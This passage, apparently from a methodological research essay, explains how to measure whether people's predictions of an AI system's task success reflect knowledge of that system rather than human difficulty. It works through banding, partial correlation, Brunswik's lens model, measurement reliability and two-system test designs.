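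Researchers should therefore give participants a second set of items, drawn at random from the tasks people bring to the system, and report the scores on both sets. This natural sample needs to be large when the system is strong. If the system fails 5% of tasks, 100 items will contain only about five failures, too few to show whether a participant can predict them. A sample of 1,000, divided among participants, would contain about fifty. Researchers could also use this sample to adjust statistically for human difficulty, since the adjustment doesn't require equal numbers of items in each cell.

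## How to measure what people know about an AI beyond human difficulty

The tasks that people bring to an AI system rarely form a crossed set, so researchers who test people on a natural sample of tasks have to separate human difficulty from knowledge of the system when they analyse the answers. A participant's *residual accuracy* is the part of their predictive accuracy that remains after this adjustment. The simplest way to measure it is to compare items that people find equally hard. Regression can adjust for several measures of difficulty at once. Comparing participants' predictions about the system with predictions about a person requires no difficulty ratings. All of these methods miss a participant's knowledge that a particular system fails where people fail, so detecting it requires a test with two systems.

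### Comparing items of equal human difficulty

A researcher can sort items into bands by the share of people who fail them, then check within each band whether the participant gave higher predictions to the items the system passed than to those it failed.

System A in the earlier example passed 45 of 50 easy items and 15 of 50 hard ones. Suppose a participant who knows nothing about A predicts an 80% chance of success on every easy item and 40% on every hard one. Across all 100 items, their average prediction is 70% for the items A passed and 45% for those it failed, which looks like knowledge of A. Within each difficulty band, the two averages are equal, because the participant gave every item in the band the same prediction.

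Wide bands don't fully remove the confound, since items in the same band still differ in difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, splitting the items at the median removes about 64% of the variance in difficulty, and using five bands with equal numbers of items removes about 90%. But narrow bands require many items. With 100 items in five bands, a system that fails 5% of the time fails about one item per band, which is too few for a comparison.

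Qiu and colleagues used bands like these to describe how models perform on exam questions. Nobody appears to have used them to score people's predictions about an AI. The bands are still a useful check on a regression, because they don't assume that success falls in a straight line as difficulty rises.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after removing what each shares with a third. Write *P* for a participant's predictions, *S* for the system's success rate on each item and *D* for human difficulty. The partial correlation between predictions and success is

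(*r*PS − *r*PD × *r*SD) / √((1 − *r*PD²)(1 − *r*SD²)).

Suppose that a participant's predictions correlate 0.40 with success and −0.70 with human difficulty, and that success correlates −0.50 with human difficulty. If the participant relied only on human difficulty, we would expect their predictions to correlate −0.70 × −0.50 = 0.35 with success. The actual correlation is 0.05 higher. Dividing this difference by √(0.51 × 0.75), or 0.62, gives a residual accuracy of 0.08.

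Human difficulty alone explains 25% of the variation in the system's success, and adding the participant's predictions raises this to 25.5%. After human difficulty is controlled for, the correlation between the predictions and success is 0.08, which is close to zero, although the uncontrolled correlation of 0.40 would make the participant look moderately well informed.

An estimate as small as 0.08 is also hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.27, and a study would need roughly 1,200 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 0.08. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem, because they all make predictions about the same results. Dreyfuss and Raux collected 10,021 predictions about ChatGPT, but they covered only 414 answers.

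If the system attempts each item only once, each result is a pass or a fail, so researchers can use logistic regression instead. They first predict the result from human difficulty, then add the participant's prediction and see whether the fit improves. Putting predictions and human difficulty into the same regression, rather than the separate ones that Dreyfuss and Raux ran, would estimate residual accuracy directly.

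### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists who study judgement break accuracy down in a more general way. Egon Brunswik described people as using a "lens" of imperfect cues to judge something they can't observe, as a doctor might use a patient's temperature and pulse to judge an infection. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which applies this lens model to language models that imitate survey respondents, distinguishes a cue's validity (how strongly it relates to the truth) from its utilisation (how strongly it shapes the judgement). *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites a review by Karelaia and Hogarth which found that people systematically give cues the wrong weight.

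In a success-prediction test, the AI's success is what the participant can't observe, and human difficulty is a cue. The lens model equation divides the correlation between predictions and success into two parts:

*r* = *G* · *R*e · *R*s + *C* · √(1 − *R*e²) · √(1 − *R*s²).

*R*e is the correlation between the system's success and the best linear estimate of it from the cues. *R*s is the same correlation for the participant's predictions. *G* is the correlation between the two estimates, so it shows whether the participant weights the cues in the right proportions. *C* is the correlation between the parts of success and of the predictions that these estimates leave unexplained.

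In the example, with human difficulty as the only cue, *R*e is 0.50 and *R*s is 0.70. *G* is 1 because both success and predictions fall as difficulty rises. The first part is 1 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, so 0.35 of the participant's 0.40 comes from the shared cue. The second part is 0.08 × 0.87 × 0.71 = 0.05. With a single cue and *G* equal to 1, *C* equals the partial correlation.

In a crossed item set, *R*e is zero, so the first part disappears. A participant with the same *R*s and *C* would then have a correlation of only 0.06.

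*C* can be misleading if the system's success and the participant's predictions aren't linearly related to human difficulty. Suppose the system succeeds on everything except the items hardest for humans, and the participant predicts exactly this. A straight line fits both patterns badly in the same places, so the residuals correlate even though both patterns depend only on human difficulty. Fitting a curve, or comparing items within narrow bands of human difficulty, avoids this mistake.

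### When human difficulty is measured with too few people

All these calculations assume an accurate measure of human difficulty. If only a few people have attempted each item, their results are a noisy measure of its difficulty, and adjusting for them removes only part of the confound.

Suppose the participant in the example has no residual accuracy, so that predictions and success correlate at exactly 0.35. If the researcher measures human difficulty with a reliability of 0.6, both of its correlations shrink by a factor of √0.6. The one with predictions becomes −0.54 and the one with success becomes −0.39. Their product is only 0.21, and the formula gives

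(0.35 − 0.21) / √(0.706 × 0.85) = 0.18.

The analysis gives a residual accuracy of 0.18 for someone whose true residual accuracy is zero. A reliability of 0.6 is realistic, because three human answers per puzzle gave roughly that value for the Dutch word puzzles. The table shows how the error shrinks as similar items get more human answers.

| Human answers per item | Reliability | Reported residual accuracy when the true value is zero |
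|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Adding more items makes a false finding more likely. With a reliability of 0.6, a test of 100 items would falsely show statistically significant knowledge about 43% of the time, and one of 400 items about 95% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) describe the same problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both increase in hot weather. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the link between them, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, 92% of the runs produced a false finding.

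Westfall and Yarkoni also found that errors could be most common at moderate levels of reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, show that this pattern comes from assuming that the predictor and the control variable are equally unreliable, so it does not imply that a rough measure of difficulty is worse than none. If only the reliability of the control variable changes, a better measure always leaves less of the false association. Collecting more human answers per item therefore always helps in success-prediction tests.

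By contrast, if the system gets too few attempts, the noise in its results makes real residual accuracy look smaller but doesn't create any where there is none.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend correcting for measurement error with a structural equation model, which treats measured difficulty as an imperfect measure of true difficulty. Researchers can estimate the measure's reliability by splitting the people who attempted the items into two groups and comparing their results. If they can't do that, they can repeat the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. In the example with a true value of zero, assuming a reliability of 0.5 gives −0.13, the correct 0.6 gives zero, and 0.7 gives 0.07. Because the sign of the result depends on the assumed reliability, a researcher with no better information about it couldn't claim to have found that people know anything about the AI beyond human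 difficulty.

The residual accuracy of 0.08 in the first example is just as fragile. If the researcher's measure of human difficulty had a reliability of 0.875, correcting for the noise would raise the expected correlation from 0.35 to 0.40 and reduce the residual accuracy to zero.

Difficulty ratings from a language model are an even weaker substitute for human data. Li and colleagues found that models' estimates correlated with students' results at only 0.28 on average. If the errors in such estimates are random, adjusting for the estimates would reduce a false residual only from 0.35 to 0.33.

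### Adjusting for the participant's own sense of difficulty

As with crossed sets, participants can still predict better by judging how hard an item looks, even when human difficulty is equal. For example, adding two ten-digit numbers looks hard, but most adults can do it with pencil and paper. A small language model without a calculator might get it wrong. A participant who predicted failure only because the sum looks hard would then be scored as knowing something about the model, and adjusting for the share of people who fail wouldn't correct this error.

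Researchers can ask participants to rate how hard each item seems and include the rating in the regression alongside measured human difficulty. A single rating is noisy, so it is better to collect several, such as how hard the participant found the item, how sure they are of their answer, and what share of people they think would get it right.

Participants who rate an item's difficulty just before predicting the AI's success may rely on difficulty more than they otherwise would. If they rate it just afterwards, they may call an item hard because they predicted that the AI would fail. Adjusting for perceived difficulty then also removes knowledge of the AI. Collecting the ratings in a separate session, days earlier or later, reduces both problems.

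### Using predictions about a person as a baseline

Researchers can also measure perceived difficulty by having a second group predict whether a randomly chosen person will answer the same items correctly. These predictions reflect whatever makes an item look easy or hard for people, including false impressions, without anyone having to rate its difficulty.

The researcher compares both groups' predictions with the AI's results. Suppose the first group's predictions about the AI correlate 0.40 with the AI's success, and the second group's predictions about a person correlate 0.38 with it. The second group did almost as well without thinking about the AI, so there is little evidence that the first group knows anything specific to the AI. If the second group's correlation were 0.10, the first group must have used information that doesn't come from judging people.

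This comparison is stronger than the regressions because it doesn't depend on choosing the right measure of difficulty or the right curve. But the researcher has to assign participants to the groups at random and compare individuals with individuals. Averaging twenty people's predictions removes much of their noise, so the average would usually beat one person's predictions even if everybody knew the same things. A correlation is a better measure here than the size of the errors, because people expect an AI to do better than a person. The group predicting the AI could have smaller errors just by being right about its overall success rate.

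Dreyfuss and Raux collected predictions about a person and about ChatGPT, so they could score the predictions about a person against ChatGPT's answers as a baseline. But they had only about six of those predictions per question on average, so the baseline would be rough.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* also makes this comparison, but for predictions of choices rather than success. One group predicted GPT-4o's choices, and 300 new participants predicted other people's choices. The link between participants' own choices and their predictions was on average 0.87 times as strong for the AI as for people. Differences in age and timing could have affected this figure, since the group predicting people's choices was older (44 on average, compared with 37) and took part eight months later.

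The researchers also checked whether noise in participants' choices had weakened the link. A careless choice may not reflect how generous someone is, so the researchers used choices in similar decisions to correct for this. The correction strengthened the link for both AI and people in all six decisions where they could apply it. In the decision with doubled tokens, the link was slightly stronger for the AI before the correction (0.49 against 0.47) but stronger for people afterwards (0.64 against 0.55). A comparison of two groups can therefore be wrong if the researcher measures one group's judgements more precisely than the other's.

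### The objection that adjustment removes real knowledge

Knowing that a system struggles where people struggle is useful. Suppose an accountant has used System A for a year and learned that it handles routine entries well but makes mistakes on the ones that junior staff get wrong. The accountant now checks only the hard entries. Success-prediction tests are supposed to detect this kind of understanding, but the accountant's residual accuracy is zero, the same as that of a newcomer who has never used an AI and assumes that it fails where people do.

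Research on what predicts AI failures supports the objection. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that Zhou and colleagues found that human-estimated difficulty predicted language models' performance well, but that people didn't use it well when trying to spot the models' errors. If many users fail to apply this cue, a measure that gives no credit for applying it properly could give a careful user the same score as a careless one.

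More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Zoh and colleagues point out that the correlations are the same whether a third variable is a confounder, which produces a misleading association, or a mediator, which is a step in how one thing affects another. Human difficulty is a confounder for the newcomer but closer to a mediator for the accountant, who learned to use it from a year of experience. The partial correlation is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to tell which role human difficulty plays.

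Partial correlations also don't measure how much weight a person gives to human difficulty. In the mathematics experiment, participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell three to five times as steeply with difficulty as its results did. If a participant shrank all the differences between their predictions by the same factor to match the slope of the results, they would understand ChatGPT much better, but every correlation would stay the same.

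A person with low residual accuracy may still understand something about the system. Researchers should also report the original accuracy, since it shows how well the person would do on similar tasks. But it can't show whether the person learned anything about this system or would have made the same predictions about any other. To find out, researchers have to change the system and check whether the person's predictions change.

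### Testing people on two systems

In a two-system test, participants see examples of how two AI systems perform, one whose success depends on human difficulty and one whose success doesn't. They then predict how each will do on the same new items. Participants who have learned about the systems should rely on human difficulty only when predicting the first system's success.

Systems A and B from the earlier example would work well, because both get 60% of all items right. The table shows average predictions from three hypothetical participants. The last column is the difference between easy and hard items for A, minus the same difference for B.

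| | A, easy items | A, hard items | B, easy items | B, hard items | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60 points |
| Has learned about both | 85% | 35% | 65% | 60% | 45 points |
| Projects human difficulty onto both | 85% | 40% | 85% | 40% | 0 points |
| Ignores difficulty for both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

If the researcher had tested only System A, the first two participants would have looked almost the same. Their predictions for System B show that only one of them has learned how the systems differ. The accountant also gets credit on this test for knowing that System A fails on hard entries, as long as they have had a chance to learn about System B too.

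The two systems should have similar overall accuracy, because high expectations of a system can flatten the slope even when projection is equally strong. Randomly assigned neutral names prevent participants from relying on what they have heard about a company's product.

Participants who see two systems may guess that the researcher wants them to treat the systems differently, but they would still have to learn which one is harder to predict from human difficulty. To avoid this guessing, the researcher could show each participant only one system and compare the two groups. A third group could see a system that gets 30% of easy items and 90% of hard ones right. If this group predicted more success on the harder items, they would have completely overcome the usual assumption that AI does better on what people find easy.

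Researchers can use existing AI systems. In the mathematics experiment, Bard's accuracy fell about three times as steeply with human difficulty as GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was also more accurate overall. A single model can also behave differently at different reasoning settings or on different kinds of task, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the text and visual questions in the civil service exams. With those questions, researchers could test whether participants rely less on human difficulty when predicting the model's success on the visual ones.

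No published study appears to have run this test. Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment had no second AI whose success depended on human difficulty. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026), participants did predict the behaviour of several algorithms. Their accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met three conditions (availability, compactness and alignment) and 54% for those that didn't. Alignment here means roughly that the algorithm applies an idea the way a person would, so the high accuracy could come from participants predicting what they would do themselves. A two-system test of human difficulty is meant to resolve this ambiguity.

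### Separating difficulty for people from difficulty for language models

A participant might also know which tasks are generally hard for language models without knowing anything about the system being tested. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows how a researcher could adjust for this general knowledge. The study examined how well 12 language models judged their own answers, not how well people predict AI. After answering a question, each model rated its effort, ability and confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers tested whether these ratings predicted which answers were wrong.

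As a control, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave every question two difficulty ratings, one for a typical language model and one for a typical college graduate. Both ratings were entered into a logistic regression before one of the self-ratings was added. The table shows how much each self-rating improved the fit on the easier set of tasks, averaged over the 12 models. The measure is McFadden's pseudo-*R*², on which 0 means no improvement and values around 0.2 already indicate a very good fit.

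| Control variables | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of question and answer | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Difficulty for people | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Difficulty for language models | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Difficulty for people and for language models | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Most of the improvement remained after controlling for length but disappeared after controlling for difficulty. Difficulty for people explained a large share of it, and difficulty for language models explained even more. Adding difficulty for people to a regression that already included difficulty for language models made almost no difference. Much of what seemed to be a model's knowledge of its own answers was therefore information an outside model could get from the question.

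Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that the self-ratings mostly remained statistically significant after controlling for difficulty for people. On the harder tasks, however, effort was significant for only 6 of the 12 models. Significance is also weak evidence here, because the difficulty ratings came from one model and are probably noisy. Some of the remaining improvement could reflect difficulty that the ratings failed to capture. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may not reflect true difficulty and suggest collecting ratings from people with different levels of expertise.

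The same design would work better for predictions made by people if researchers measured how hard each item is for humans and for language models, instead of asking a model to rate both. They could control for the share of people who fail each item and the average failure rate of several other language models on it. If a participant's predictions are still accurate after both adjustments, the participant knows something about this particular system, unless another clue explains the accuracy.

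### Other explanations for high or low residual accuracy

Topic is one such clue. Suppose the system does better on history than on popular music, people find the two topics equally hard, and participants expect an AI to know more about history. Topic then becomes a second cue in the lens model. If it correlates 0.30 with the system's success and 0.10 with predictions, it contributes 0.03 to the participant's correlation of 0.40. Human difficulty contributes 0.35, which leaves 0.05. Topic accounts for 0.03 of that and everything else for 0.02, so more than half of what looked like knowledge of individual items was a general belief about topics.

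Length can have a similar effect, since people may expect long questions to be harder for both people and an AI. Reputation is harder to measure. Someone who has read that chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry" can predict that failure without ever having used one. Whether this counts as knowledge of the system depends on the purpose of the test. It would count in a study of what the public knows about AI, but not in a study of whether a training course taught people anything new.

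Adjusting for these clues, like adjusting for human difficulty, can also remove real knowledge. A user who has learned from experience that a system is weak on popular music should get credit for knowing that. Researchers can therefore report results after each adjustment, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did with their different controls. Readers can then see how much accuracy depends on difficulty, on topic and length, and on what is true of language models generally.

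Low residual accuracy may only mean that participants haven't seen enough of the system. System B does equally well on easy and hard items, but after five examples of each, there is about a one-in-six chance that it will seem at least 40 percentage points better on the easy ones. After twenty of each, the chance is below 1%. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, participants who received feedback changed their estimates of a partner's score mainly during the first four to six sets of questions, which is 48 to 72 questions. They were learning only how good the partner was overall, and learning which items a system fails would probably take many more examples. A researcher who finds no residual accuracy after a short introduction to a system therefore can't conclude that people are unable to learn it.
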